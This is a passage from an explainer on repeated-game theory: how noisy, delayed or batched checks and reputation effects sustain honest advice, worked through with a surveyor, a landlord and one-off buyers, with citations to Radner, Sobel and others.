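Listeners often can't improve a check, but they can decide which results to count as bad. Suppose that buyers discover faults of varying seriousness, at the rates below, and that g = 1:

| Faults that count against the surveyor | p | q | ℓ | Best value (v) | Discount threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Only faults that are expensive to repair | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
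| Only faults that make the house unsafe | 0.005 | 0.15 | 30 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The best choice is the most lenient test that still deters the adviser. The surveyor with a discount factor of 0.89 is just patient enough to be deterred by the third test, under which buyers overlook 85% of dishonest reports. If her discount factor were 0.8, buyers would have to count all expensive faults and would therefore lose more good advice.

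They gain nothing by counting cheap faults as well. Substituting the formula for v into the threshold gives

δ ≥ g/(g + q − (1 + g)p).

Counting another kind of fault therefore lowers the threshold only if that fault follows dishonest reports more than 1 + g times as often as it follows honest ones. Cheap faults turn up exactly twice as often after dishonest surveys (30%) as after honest ones (15%). Counting them leaves the threshold unchanged and reduces v from 0.89 to 0.67.

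Buyers could impose longer suspensions for the more damning of the faults they count. Green and Porter mention a similar option for a cartel, which could make the length of a price war depend on how far the price had fallen.

The case for leniency depends on the surveyor responding to incentives. If some surveyors lied whatever the consequences, a lenient test would leave them in business longer.

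A greater temptation to lie calls for more convincing evidence rather than a stricter test. If g rises to 4, a result has to be more than five times as likely after a lie to be worth counting. The test that counts any fault has a likelihood ratio of only 4, so it can't keep even the most patient surveyor honest. The test that counts only expensive faults still can if her discount factor is at least 0.94, and it gives her an average payoff of 0.56. If her discount factor is 0.97 or more, buyers can count only the faults that make a house unsafe, which raises her average payoff to 0.86.

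## Is enough patience always sufficient for honest reporting?

When listeners appear only once, false alarms reduce an honest adviser's earnings by the same share however patient she is. If the likelihood ratio ℓ is no more than 1 + g, she can't be honest at all. This seems to contradict the folk theorem, under which sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which the theorem holds even if players see only a noisy public signal of one another's conduct.

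This does not contradict the theorem, which applies when all the players are long-lived. Suppose the surveyor stops serving one-off buyers and works instead for a landlord who buys a house every month and expects to continue for years.

### Moving value instead of destroying it

One-off buyers punish the surveyor for a bad result by turning down advice that would have helped them, so nobody benefits from her loss. If she works for the landlord, the two can arrange for the landlord to gain what she loses.

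Wolitzky illustrates the idea simply with two business partners who can pay each other. Each has a separate public result, and whoever gets a bad result pays the other a fixed sum large enough to make shirking unprofitable. The payments cancel out on average, so both partners get the full benefit of working together.

The surveyor could also give the landlord a refund of g/(q − p) after every bad result. With g = 1, p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, that is 2.2 periods' pay. A lie earns her one period's pay but raises her expected refund by the same amount, so she gains nothing. If she is honest, she still pays an average of 0.11 of a period's pay in refunds each month, which the landlord can return as a monthly retainer. When one-off buyers suspended her after complaints, the same 0.11 was lost.

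No court has to enforce the refund. She pays it because the landlord would otherwise stop hiring her, and her future work is worth more than 2.2 periods' pay if δ is at least 0.69. Refunds can work even where suspensions can't. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, no suspension by one-off buyers is long enough to keep her honest. A refund of five periods' pay, balanced by a retainer of 1.5, keeps her honest once δ reaches 0.83, provided that the landlord is patient enough to keep paying the retainer.

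The folk theorem doesn't need money, because future favours can replace payments. In the example game, the landlord already does as well as possible when the surveyor is honest, so there is nothing more to take from the surveyor. But the landlord can still grant her favours. After a run of good results, the landlord might knowingly let her pass a doubtful house for an estate agent, which is worth an extra g to her. After a bad result, she loses some of these favours.

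Too many favours would defeat the purpose, but very patient players need only a few. A bad result has to cost the surveyor about 2.2 periods' pay however long the relationship lasts, so the favours at stake can be a tiny part of the whole relationship. Wolitzky gives a geometric version of this argument. As δ approaches 1, the changes in average payoff needed to deter a deviation shrink in proportion to 1 − δ. The players can shift value between them over distances of about √(1 − δ) and lose almost none of it, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches. At δ = 0.9999, the changes needed are about 0.0001 and the possible shifts are about 0.01, roughly 100 times as large. The theorem therefore guarantees outcomes as close as one likes to full honesty, but not necessarily full honesty in every period.

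### Telling deviations apart

The players can take value from the player who deviated only if they can tell who that was. The theorem's central condition is therefore that no deviation by one player produces the same probabilities of public results as a deviation by another.

Wolitzky's partners don't meet this condition if they see only whether their joint project succeeded. Suppose they agree that after a failure the first partner will do extra work for the second. This gives the first partner a reason to make an effort, but the second now gains from failure and so has a reason to shirk. With two possible actions each, the partners need at least three distinct public results, and a joint project has only two, while separate results for each partner would give them four.

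The surveyor and landlord example easily satisfies the condition. Both can see whether the landlord relied on a report, and the rate of bad results depends only on whether the surveyor was honest.

The condition does not specify how strong the evidence must be. A check with p = 0.30 and q = 0.31 satisfies it, although a bad result provides almost no information. For any such check, the theorem guarantees only that some discount factor below 1 is high enough.

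### Why one-off buyers lose out

The landlord can tolerate a dishonest report this month because honest ones will follow. A one-off buyer ignores a report they expect to be dishonest, so they can't make the same concession. This explains why noise still lowers the payoff of a long-lived player who faces short-lived ones, a result from Fudenberg and Levine (1994), *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players*.

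In the earlier working paper, Fudenberg and Levine give an example in which the long-lived player can earn at most 2 when her partners see what she does. If they see only a noisy signal of her action, her best payoff stays below 2 even as δ approaches 1. If her partner were long-lived too, the noise would make no difference in that limit, but with short-lived partners the loss disappears only as the signal becomes accurate. Fudenberg and Levine also show that, in games of this kind, noise is harmless only if the long-lived player can reach her best payoff without being tempted to deviate, which for an adviser means g = 0.

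A surveyor could also avoid most of the waste by charging one-off buyers slightly more and offering a money-back guarantee, as long as later buyers shunned her if she didn't honor it. A long-lived listener is therefore most valuable where the adviser can't pay compensation.

### Results that arrive at random

The folk theorem can still hold when results arrive late. The threads that Fudenberg and colleagues use in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* work for both noisy and accurate results, as long as every result arrives within a fixed number of periods.

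Random lags with no upper limit are harder, because neither party knows what the other has heard. The landlord may know about the leak in the April house while the surveyor still thinks all is well. Waiting longer before responding makes this less likely but never rules it out, because a result may still be on its way.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove two folk theorems for this case. The first applies to two players whose information is almost always accurate when it arrives, and it requires no communication. The second allows noisy public results and any number of players, but the players must be able to exchange messages every period, and those messages must arrive much faster than the results. The second theorem covers only outcomes that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the one-off game, which is enough here because both sides do better with honest advice than with babbling.

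When the players can exchange messages, they wait until they have probably all received a result and then report what they have seen. If their reports disagree, they return to the one-off equilibrium, which for the surveyor and the landlord means babbling. Disagreements are rare if the players wait long enough, but over a long relationship one will eventually happen. Since each thread runs separately, a disagreement ends cooperation only in its own thread.

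Both theorems assume that the length of a lag doesn't depend on what the players did, so neither covers a surveyor who lies only about the defects that take longest to appear.

### How patient is patient enough?

Folk theorems describe what happens as δ approaches 1, but real advisers have a particular δ. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive a limit that applies at every δ and in every equilibrium, whether the monitoring is public or private:

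deviation gain ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

The deviation gain is the average extra payoff per period from a plan such as "lie whenever the listener relies on me". The payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff varies from period to period over the whole relationship.

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the results. For each result, take the proportional change in its probability, square it, and average the squares using the probabilities under honest play. A check with two possible results, bad and good, gives

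p × ((q − p)/p)² + (1 − p) × ((q − p)/(1 − p))² = (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)).

In the proof, a surveyor reports honestly only if her expected future pay varies with her results, and the less informative the results are, the more it must vary. This variation must eventually lead to differences in actual pay, such as months with work and months without. A surveyor who always had work at the same rate would have nothing to lose by misreporting, so some variation in pay is unavoidable when checks are noisy.

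Because of the square root, the largest gain that the players can deter grows more slowly than the value of the future. When δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the future becomes eleven times as valuable relative to the present, but the largest deterrable gain rises only by a factor of 3.3 if the other two terms stay the same. Earlier bounds grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ) because they allowed a player's whole future to depend on a single action. Sugaya and Wolitzky use the fact that a player's future can't depend that heavily on every action at once.

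In the example game, let α be the share of periods in which the surveyor is honest and trusted, and suppose that listeners ignore her in the rest. (Periods count for less the later they come, as usual with discounting.) Her pay is 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise, so its variance is α(1 − α). If she lied whenever listeners trusted her, she would gain αg on average. Write D for the detectability of one lie. The detectability of the whole plan is αD, because she has nothing to gain or reveal when nobody hires her. The inequality becomes

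αg ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × αD × α(1 − α)).

Squaring both sides and dividing by α² gives g² ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × D(1 − α), and therefore

α ≤ 1 − g²(1 − δ)/(δD).

For g = 1 and q = 0.5, the ceilings on α compare as follows with the best that one-off buyers can achieve at any δ, which is v = 1 − g/(ℓ − 1):

| False alarm rate (p) | Detectability (D) | Ceiling at δ = 0.8 | Ceiling at δ = 0.9 | Ceiling at δ = 0.99 | Best with one-off buyers |
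|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.998 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0 |

These figures are upper bounds, and the players may fall far short of them. In the bottom row, at δ = 0.99, the inequality would allow honesty in 95% of periods, but one-off buyers who use the best rule still get none.

The ceiling also depends on how the parties can reward and punish each other. If the landlord can grant the surveyor favours as well as suspend her, her pay can be 0, 1 or 2. This wider range raises the ceiling for p = 0.3 and δ = 0.9 from 0.42 to 0.63. Refunds remove the ceiling in this case, because they can keep her honest in every period once δ reaches 0.83.

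Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near-converse. Patient players can approach any outcome that all of them prefer to an equilibrium of the game played once if detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, each player has a separate public result, and no result is extremely rare. The patience required therefore depends on the quality of the evidence. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) finds a similar trade-off in large groups, where cooperation is impossible if the information per person is much smaller than the discount rate.

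When evidence is weak, the patience required can be unrealistic. For the check with p = 0.30 and q = 0.31, detectability is about 0.0005. With g = 1 and monthly surveys, even a 90% ceiling requires a δ of about 0.99995. If the risk of the relationship ending were the only reason for discounting, the relationship would have to last about 1,750 years on average. The folk theorem still holds for this surveyor, but her landlord can't rely on it in practice.

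Waiting for late results makes honest reporting harder to sustain if the parties treat each thread separately. With monthly surveys and a lag of N = 11, a δ of 0.99 becomes 0.99¹², or about 0.89, within each thread. For p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the ceiling then falls from 0.95 to 0.33.

### A listener who would rather forgive

These arrangements depend on the landlord being willing to stop listening to the surveyor, for example if the surveyor refuses to pay a refund. But long-lived parties can renegotiate instead. Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore consider only renegotiation-proof equilibria, in which the parties never both prefer to switch to a course of play that the same equilibrium prescribes in other circumstances. This rules out equilibria in which a lie leads to permanent distrust.

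In their simplest example, an adviser knows whether the right answer to a question is yes or no, and a decision-maker has to choose. In one version, no is right two times in three. The decision-maker gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, while the adviser gets 1 for every yes decision. If the adviser is honest and the decision-maker follows the advice, the decision-maker earns 1 on average and the adviser earns 1/3. Without advice, the decision-maker would always choose no and earn 2/3 on average.

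A decision-maker who earns 1 in normal times will want to call off any punishment for lying. For the punishment to survive renegotiation, the decision-maker must earn at least 1 during it, which is possible only by following honest advice. But if the decision-maker always follows the advice, the adviser can get a yes every time by lying and so isn't punished.

The decision-maker can make punishment credible by accepting a lower payoff in normal times. In the best such compromise, the adviser always tells the truth, and the decision-maker follows the advice about three times in four and otherwise says yes whatever the advice is. This earns the decision-maker just under 5/6 and the adviser about 1/2. After a lie, the decision-maker follows the advice about half the time and otherwise says no whatever the advice is. This still earns the decision-maker 5/6, so the decision-maker has no reason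 to forgive, and the adviser can't earn more than about 1/2 even by lying.

Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that the decision-maker's payoff falls short of the full payoff of 1 by at least a fixed amount that is the same for every δ, so greater patience doesn't eliminate the shortfall. In their model, the truth is revealed accurately after every period, so noise doesn't cause the shortfall.

The result depends on the listener having a single best decision in each situation. In the paper's counterexample, the listener has two equally good responses to each report, one of which can hurt the adviser. The listener can then punish a lie without being worse off, and full honesty survives. A landlord who could hire another, equally good surveyor would be in a similar position.

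### When nobody knows the discount factor

Many equilibria also rely on everyone knowing δ exactly, which is unrealistic. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies Blackwell equilibria, whose strategies remain optimal at every δ above some level.

The requirement rules out more as monitoring gets worse. If players see one another's actions, a folk theorem still holds, although they can no longer use some of the harshest punishments. If they see only noisy public results and have no public lottery, then in almost all games they can randomise between actions only in ways that would already be an equilibrium of the one-off game. If each player sees only private results that are independent of the other players' results, cooperation can disappear completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect in every period.

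People randomise only between options that are worth exactly the same to them. Suppose a lie gains an adviser 1 today and loses her 1/9 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the future losses are worth 1 today, so she is willing to randomise between lying and honesty. At δ = 0.95 they are worth about 2.1, and she strictly prefers to be honest.

Players can benefit from randomising. In one example from Cavounidis and colleagues, a good public signal has a 90% chance if both players cooperate, 80% if one defects and 10% if both do. By sometimes defecting, each player makes the other's defections much easier to detect. This raises the best equal payoff they can achieve from 1 to about 1.04, but only if they know δ precisely. The problem is more serious with private results, because a player can't tell whether the other has seen a good or a bad result. Cooperation then depends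 on players being indifferent between rewarding and punishing each other.

Honest reporting doesn't itself require anyone to randomise. Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem for noisy public results under conditions similar to those of the 1994 theorem. A surveyor and a landlord with a shared record can therefore come close to full honesty without knowing δ exactly.

One-off buyers can also deter a surveyor whose δ they don't know, but they must assume she is as impatient as she could be, and this may waste much more of her work. With g = 1, p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, if her δ is actually 0.99, a rule strict enough for a δ of 0.75 reduces her average payoff from 0.89 to 0.20.

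## Can later checking support more honesty than prompt checking?

Delay and noise each make honesty harder to sustain on their own. But Pearce and colleagues found that when results are noisy, delaying them can make cooperation possible where prompt results could not.

Suppose the surveyor's honest reports get a bad result 30% of the time and her dishonest reports 50% of the time (p = 0.3, q = 0.5 and g = 1). If complaints come in promptly, one-off buyers can't keep her honest, however patient she is.

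### Opening the results together

Suppose buyers send their verdicts to a solicitor, who opens them in pairs at the end of every second month. Until then nobody, including the surveyor, sees them. Buyers consider dropping her only if both verdicts are bad.

If she is honest in both months, both verdicts are bad with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. One lie raises this to 15%, and two raise it to 25%. The second lie adds more risk than the first (10 percentage points rather than 6), so a penalty large enough to deter one lie will also deter two. With late but accurate checks, the second lie added no risk, because the first was already certain to end her business.

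To deter a surveyor from a lie worth one month's pay, the penalty must cost her 1/0.06, or about 16.7 months' pay. An honest surveyor incurs this penalty in 9% of two-month batches, so she loses an average of 1.5 months' pay per batch, or 0.75 months' pay each month, and keeps a quarter of her pay. With prompt verdicts, she would lose an average of 1.5 months' pay every month, which is more than she earns.

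In the general version, the solicitor opens t verdicts at a time, and buyers drop her with probability π only if all t are bad. The value equation and the incentive constraint become

v = (1 − δ^t) + δ^t(1 − πp^t)v

(1 − δ)g ≤ δ^t π(q − p)p^(t−1) v.

The constraint is for a lie in the first month of the batch, which is the most tempting because the penalty is furthest away. Buyers again choose the smallest π that satisfies it, which gives

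v = 1 − [1/(1 + δ + … + δ^(t−1))] × g/(ℓ − 1).

For a very patient adviser, this is close to 1 − (1/t) × g/(ℓ − 1). The loss from noise is still g/(ℓ − 1), but she bears it once per batch instead of once per report, because a single threat deters lying in every month of the batch. Pearce and colleagues showed this for two partners who learn their last t results every t periods. The partners approach full cooperation as t grows.

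### The price in patience

Larger batches need a much more patient adviser. For the same surveyor, the results are:

| Verdicts per batch (t) | Best value (v) if very patient | Discount threshold | Average length of relationship needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | none is long enough |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.986 | 6 years |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.991 | 10 years |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.9996 | 230 years |

The last column assumes monthly surveys and no reason for discounting except the risk that the relationship ends.

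The threshold rises so fast because an honest surveyor gets six bad verdicts in a row in about one batch in 1,400, and a single lie raises that probability by only 0.05 percentage points. To outweigh one month's extra pay, the loss of trust would have to cost her more than 2,000 months' earnings.

The best batch size under this rule therefore depends on the discount factor. It is two for a surveyor with a δ of 0.99, three at 0.995, and five at 0.999. Below about 0.986, batches of any size are useless, including for the surveyor whose δ is 0.89.

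Batching verdicts also adds little when the checks are already good. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, opening verdicts in pairs raises v only from 0.89 to 0.94, while the threshold rises from 0.71 to 0.98.

### The wait for the first news

Nobody releases most real results in batches. They arrive one at a time, some sooner than others. Obara and Bhaskar cover this case with a formula for the best value that any lag distribution allows:

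v = 1 − [1/(1 + E)] × g/(ℓ − 1).

E is the expected discounted wait, in periods, before the first public result of any kind. A wait of n periods counts as δ + δ² + … + δ^n. With prompt checks, E is zero, which gives the old formula. With a fixed lag of N periods, E is δ + … + δ^N, so v is the same as for batches of N + 1.

To derive the formula, they first look for an upper limit. They suppose that the adviser needs an incentive only for her first report and will be honest without one until some news arrives. When it does, everything starts afresh, except that a bad result for the first report brings a penalty. Let γ_n be the probability that the first news takes n periods. Deterring a lie in the first report costs an honest adviser (1 − δ)g/(ℓ − 1), so the best value satisfies

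v = Σ γ_n[(1 − δ^(n+1)) + δ^(n+1) v] − (1 − δ)g/(ℓ − 1).

Since 1 − δ^(n+1) equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ + … + δ^n), collecting the terms in v and dividing by (1 − δ)(1 + E) gives the formula.

They then show that a patient adviser can reach this limit exactly, as long as no lag exceeds some fixed length. In their equilibrium, a penalty becomes possible only after N + 1 bad results in a row, all with the longest possible lag. The first report in such a run is the furthest from the penalty, so a threat that keeps it honest also keeps the later ones honest.

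With a fixed lag, a simpler rule is enough. If each result comes out one survey late (N = 1), buyers can pair January with February, March with April, and so on, and assign the pairs alternately to two threads, like those of Fudenberg and colleagues. Both results from the first pair are public by the time the first thread resumes in May, and buyers consider ending that thread only if both were bad. The threshold is about 0.993, compared with 0.986 when the solicitor opens the verdicts in pairs.

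### Why an irregular lag does worse

Suppose that half of all faults come to light before the next survey and the other half two surveys later. The average lag is still one period, but the first news tends to arrive sooner. January's result comes out at once half the time. In another quarter of cases, January's result is delayed but February's comes out at once. In the remaining quarter, everyone waits two periods for January's result. The average wait for the first news is therefore 0.75 periods instead of 1, and the surveyor's best value falls from 0.25 to 0.14.

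The effect can be much larger. If half of the faults appeared at once and the other half took ten years, the average lag would be five years. But the average wait for the first news would be less than one period, because each new survey has an even chance of producing a result immediately. The best value could therefore never exceed 0.25, whereas with a fixed lag of five years it would be close to 1 for a patient enough surveyor.

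Obara and Bhaskar prove that, for patient advisers and noisy checks, varying the lag without changing its average never raises the best value. With accurate checks, an irregular lag did raise it. When checks are noisy, each new piece of news can show that the threatened penalty is no longer possible. Buyers then need a new threat, and false alarms will sometimes trigger it against an honest adviser. A solicitor could prevent this by holding back the early verdicts and opening them all on a fixed date.

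### When the benefit disappears

Waiting helps only by spreading the losses from false alarms over more reports. If honest reports never get a bad result, there are no such losses, and a lag only raises the discount threshold. This is consistent with *Dynamic Games with Information Lag* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2010), which found that a lag often improves efficiency when monitoring is imperfect but never does when it is perfect.

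The gain also depends on keeping the adviser from learning any verdict early, which is hard in practice because an unhappy buyer is likely to call the surveyor before telling anyone else. Suppose the surveyor learns privately that January's verdict was good, as it is 70% of the time when she is honest. The two verdicts can no longer both be bad, so she can lie in February without risk. A February buyer who foresees this won't hire her unless a false survey would do him very little harm. That leaves only January's survey in the batch, and a single verdict can't keep her honest.

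The problem is worse with larger batches. In a batch of six, her sixth survey would be honest only if the first five verdicts had all been bad, which happens in about one batch in 400.

Waiting matters much less if the listener is long-lived, like the landlord who can reward the surveyor as well as punish her. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, compare relationships in which everyone sees each result with ones in which a mediator sees the results and keeps them secret. Secrecy never hurts in their model, but it hardly changes how fast the losses shrink as δ approaches 1 when the parties can shift future value between them and the results show who deviated.

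In games with a finite number of actions, such as the example game, the loss with public results is roughly proportional to √(1 − δ). Secrecy can reduce this loss by a factor of at most about √(−ln(1 − δ)), apart from constants. As δ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, that factor grows only from 2.1 to 3.0, while √(1 − δ) falls to a tenth of its value.

Sugaya and Wolitzky explain that pooling results over many periods makes the evidence more precise but requires larger rewards and punishments. Larger punishments are harder to carry out by transferring value between the parties, so more of the punishment has to destroy value, and this loss nearly cancels the gain from better evidence. They attribute the large gain that Pearce and colleagues found to a setting where such transfers are impossible, as they also are with one-off buyers. Their result concerns very patient parties, and they note that secrecy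 can be quite valuable when parties are less patient.

### Judging a whole track record

Punishing an adviser only when every result is bad wastes most of the evidence. For example, a surveyor with five bad verdicts out of six goes unpunished, although her record is much more typical of a liar than of an honest surveyor. Buyers could instead compare the number of bad results with the number they would expect from an honest adviser.

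Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, analyzed rules of this kind, which he called review strategies. In his main example, a principal hires an agent and sees only whether each period's work succeeds, which depends on both effort and luck. The principal pays a constant wage for R periods and then counts the successes. If the agent has met a quota, a new review begins. Otherwise, the wage and effort are those of the one-off game for a penalty phase, and then a new review begins.

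The quota is the number of successes expected from an agent who makes the agreed effort, minus a margin of error. Radner lets this margin grow faster than √R but slower than R. Random variation in the number of successes grows like √R, so over a long review an agent who makes the agreed effort almost never misses the quota through bad luck. The margin also shrinks as a share of R, so it leaves proportionally less room for shirking.

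Suppose a review covers 100 of the surveyor's reports and she passes with no more than 40 bad results, ten above the honest average of 30. An honest surveyor fails about 1% of these reviews, and one who lies every time fails 97%. But the margin leaves room for occasional lies, since 50 lies would add only ten bad results on average. If the margin grows in proportion to R^(3/4), where R is the number of reports, a review of 10,000 reports allows 316 extra bad results. An honest surveyor would practically never exceed that margin, and lying in about 16% of reports would use it up on average.

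Radner proves that sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to an efficient outcome in this way. He adds that reliable statistical evidence takes time to collect, so the more heavily an agent discounts the future, the less the threat deters them.

Radner's agents see their own results as they go along and take advantage of this. An honest surveyor would have the 60 good results she needs after about 86 reports, and could then lie in the remaining 14 at no risk. One with 41 bad results would also lose nothing by lying, because she could no longer reach 60. Radner suggests paying the agent a share of any successes above the quota, and lengthening the penalty phase for agents who miss the quota by more.

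The surveyor's principal can tolerate some coasting because it takes up only a small part of a long review. In a review of 10,000 reports, the final stretch where he can safely coast is less than 5% of the total. One-off buyers are less tolerant, since nobody would choose to hire him for report number 95.

### A manager's forecasts

Company managers regularly make claims that investors can check only later. *The Forward-looking Disclosures of Corporate Managers* (Gropp, Karapandza and Opferkuch, 2016) quotes the warning in Microsoft's annual report for 2013 that actual results may differ materially from its forward-looking statements. One missed forecast is therefore weak evidence about the manager who made it.

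Stocken (2000), in *Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure*, models a manager who makes unverifiable statements to an investor about private information. If they meet only once, the statements convey nothing. If they meet repeatedly, the investor can compare the statements with the accounts that follow. The manager then tells the truth almost all the time, provided that the manager is patient enough, the accounts are useful enough for judging whether the statements were true, and the investor assesses the manager's record over a long enough period.

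In the example game, these conditions concern the discount factor δ, the likelihood ratio ℓ and the review length R. The condition on R is the least obvious, because it means an investor who reacts to every missed forecast may get less honesty than one who waits for a longer record.

Contracts can also work better over a longer period. *The Disciplining Role of Accounting in the Long Run* (Arya, Glover and colleagues, 2004) studies an agent whose output everyone sees and who has private information about productivity. The best one-period contract makes no use of the agent's productivity report, but the report can become valuable when the contract tracks output over two periods.

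The evidence from real disclosures is indirect. Gropp and colleagues counted forward-looking statements in American companies' annual reports. Their theory predicts that managers of profitable or opaque firms will forecast accurately, because they have the most to gain from being believed. Among firms without a credit rating, those that were more profitable or needed more finance made more of these statements. The relationship was much weaker among rated firms. This fits the idea that managers value their credibility, but counting forecasts doesn't measure whether they were honest.

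### How many results does a review need?

Suppose that an honest adviser's reports turn out right 80% of the time and a dishonest adviser's 70% of the time. A listener wants a test that wrongly fails an honest adviser 5% of the time and catches a dishonest one 80% of the time. The standard formula for the number of results, using a normal approximation, is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3))/(0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109.

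1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate. The adviser fails the review if about 80 or fewer of the 109 reports were right. Failing the review has a likelihood ratio of about 16, compared with 1.5 for a single wrong report.

The number depends heavily on the gap in accuracy. Telling 70% from 50% takes only 35 results, but telling 80% from 75% takes 419.

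These have to be resolved reports, so the listener must also wait for the last ones to come back. If an adviser makes m reports a month and each takes L months to check, the review takes about 109/m + L months:

| Reports per month | Time to check each report | Time until 109 results are in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 9.4 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 1.9 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 1.1 years |

Faster checks would hardly help an adviser who reports rarely, because nearly all of the wait is spent collecting enough reports. A manager who issues one forecast a quarter, for example, would need more than 27 years, and few stay in the job that long. When an adviser reports often, the checking lag makes up almost all of the wait. If listeners ever learn the truth about only a third of the reports, collecting enough of them takes three times as long. The adviser who makes ten reports a month would then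 need almost four years.

The calculation also assumes that the results are independent. If 109 forecasts all depend on whether there is a recession, investors may learn little more from them than from one forecast. Radner likewise assumes that luck is independent from one period to the next, and says that his analysis would not hold in general if the agent learned something at the start that mattered throughout.

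### From detecting liars to deterring lies

A test that distinguishes a habitual liar from an honest adviser may not deter an occasional lie. In a review of 109 reports with a cutoff of 80, one extra lie changes the outcome only if the adviser is exactly on the borderline, so it raises her chance of failing by about 0.3 percentage points. With g = 1, failing would have to cost her about 350 reports' pay to deter that lie.

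If she doesn't see her results during the review, and failing it ends her listeners' trust for good, she stays honest at a discount factor of about 0.998 or more. Her relationship with her listeners would then have to last about 535 reports on average, which is about 45 years at one report a month or four and a half years at ten a month. Her average payoff would be about 0.8. If her listeners instead reacted promptly to each single result, results this noisy would support no honesty at all.

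Counting results is far less demanding than waiting for a run of bad ones. To reach the same payoff with the all-bad rule, listeners would need batches of ten results and a relationship lasting about 24 million reports.

Even a well-designed review does little to deter a single, very valuable lie. A manager who issues 108 honest forecasts and one false one about a merger raises the risk of failing by 0.3 percentage points, the same as if the lie were about next month's sales. If the merger lie is worth ten times as much, the penalty for failing the review must be ten times as large to prevent it.

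## What changes when the listener does not know what kind of adviser it has?

Investors who knew that a manager was calculating would expect a lie about a valuable merger and ignore what the manager said about it, even if the manager had a long record of honesty. In practice, investors often can't tell calculating managers from those who would be honest however much they could gain by lying.

Reputation then includes the listener's belief about what kind of adviser they have, as well as the threat to stop listening. Suppose that nine in ten surveyors are honest and always report what they find, while the tenth is strategic and lies when lying benefits them. Buyers know these proportions and rely on a survey if there is at least an even chance that the surveyor is reporting honestly.

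### One well-timed lie

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. In the model, people build a reputation for credibility by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and Sobel works out when they gain by exploiting that reputation.

Suppose buyers know when the surveyor will retire. If they also knew that she was strategic, they would ignore all her surveys. But if they think there is only a 10% chance that she is strategic, checks are prompt and accurate, g = 1 and δ = 0.99, they rely on even her last survey. They know a strategic surveyor would lie in it, but she is probably honest. A strategic surveyor therefore reports honestly every month until the last, so that buyers still believe her when she lies in that final survey.

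If results come out after three more surveys (N = 3), she lies in each of the last four, and buyers rely on all four. She does not start lying earlier as long as (1 + g)(1 − δ^(N+1)) ≤ 1, the same condition under which she stayed honest when her career had no fixed end.

Her honest surveys don't make buyers more confident in the meantime, because a strategic surveyor would have made them too. True reports build trust only if some strategic advisers would already have lied. Suppose three in ten surveyors are honest, checks are prompt and two surveys remain. In equilibrium, four of the seven strategic surveyors lie in the first survey and lose their business. This leaves three honest and three strategic surveyors, so a first survey that is confirmed as true raises buyers' belief that the surveyor is honest from 30% to 50%.

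The stakes also affect when a strategic surveyor lies. At δ = 0.89, an honest future is worth about eight months' pay, so the surveyor turns down a bribe of one month's pay but takes an unexpected bribe of 20 months' pay. A buyer therefore can't tell from fifty accurate surveys of ordinary houses whether the surveyor would take a large bribe on the fifty-first.

### Lies that could be mistakes

In these examples a single lie exposes the surveyor. Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is noisy, such as a company insider or a financial guru who makes announcements and trades on them. When an announcement proves false, the public can't tell whether the insider lied or made an honest mistake. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain that he is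 doing so. The published version (1992) concludes that regulators may need to restrict trading by insiders where truthfulness is hard to verify.

Suppose that honest surveyors are wrong 10% of the time and strategic ones 40% of the time. A buyer who is 90% sure of the surveyor's honesty and then learns of an error should revise that figure to

(0.9 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.09/0.13 ≈ 69%.

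A second error reduces the probability that the adviser is honest to 36%. The buyer starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of honesty. Each error divides the odds by 4 (the likelihood ratio ℓ), and each accurate survey multiplies them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so it takes four accurate surveys to make up for one error. The odds never reach zero, so even after ten errors in a row there would be a tiny chance that the adviser was honest and very unlucky.

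A strategic surveyor who is wrong 40% of the time could be lying in a third of her surveys and making honest mistakes in a tenth of the rest. If she lied less often, she would lose her reputation more slowly, even if buyers knew how often strategic surveyors lied:

| Share of surveys that are lies | Error rate | Belief after one error | Speed at which evidence builds up | Lies told before the same loss of trust |
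|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 40% | 69% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 7 | 23% | 80% | 1/4.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 20 | 14.5% | 86% | 1/31 | 4.7 |

The last two columns compare each row with the first, using the average change per survey in the logarithm of the odds. Lying in one survey in twenty lets the adviser tell almost five times as many lies in total, but telling them takes about thirty times as long, so only a patient adviser would lie this rarely.

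### Relying on out-of-date trust

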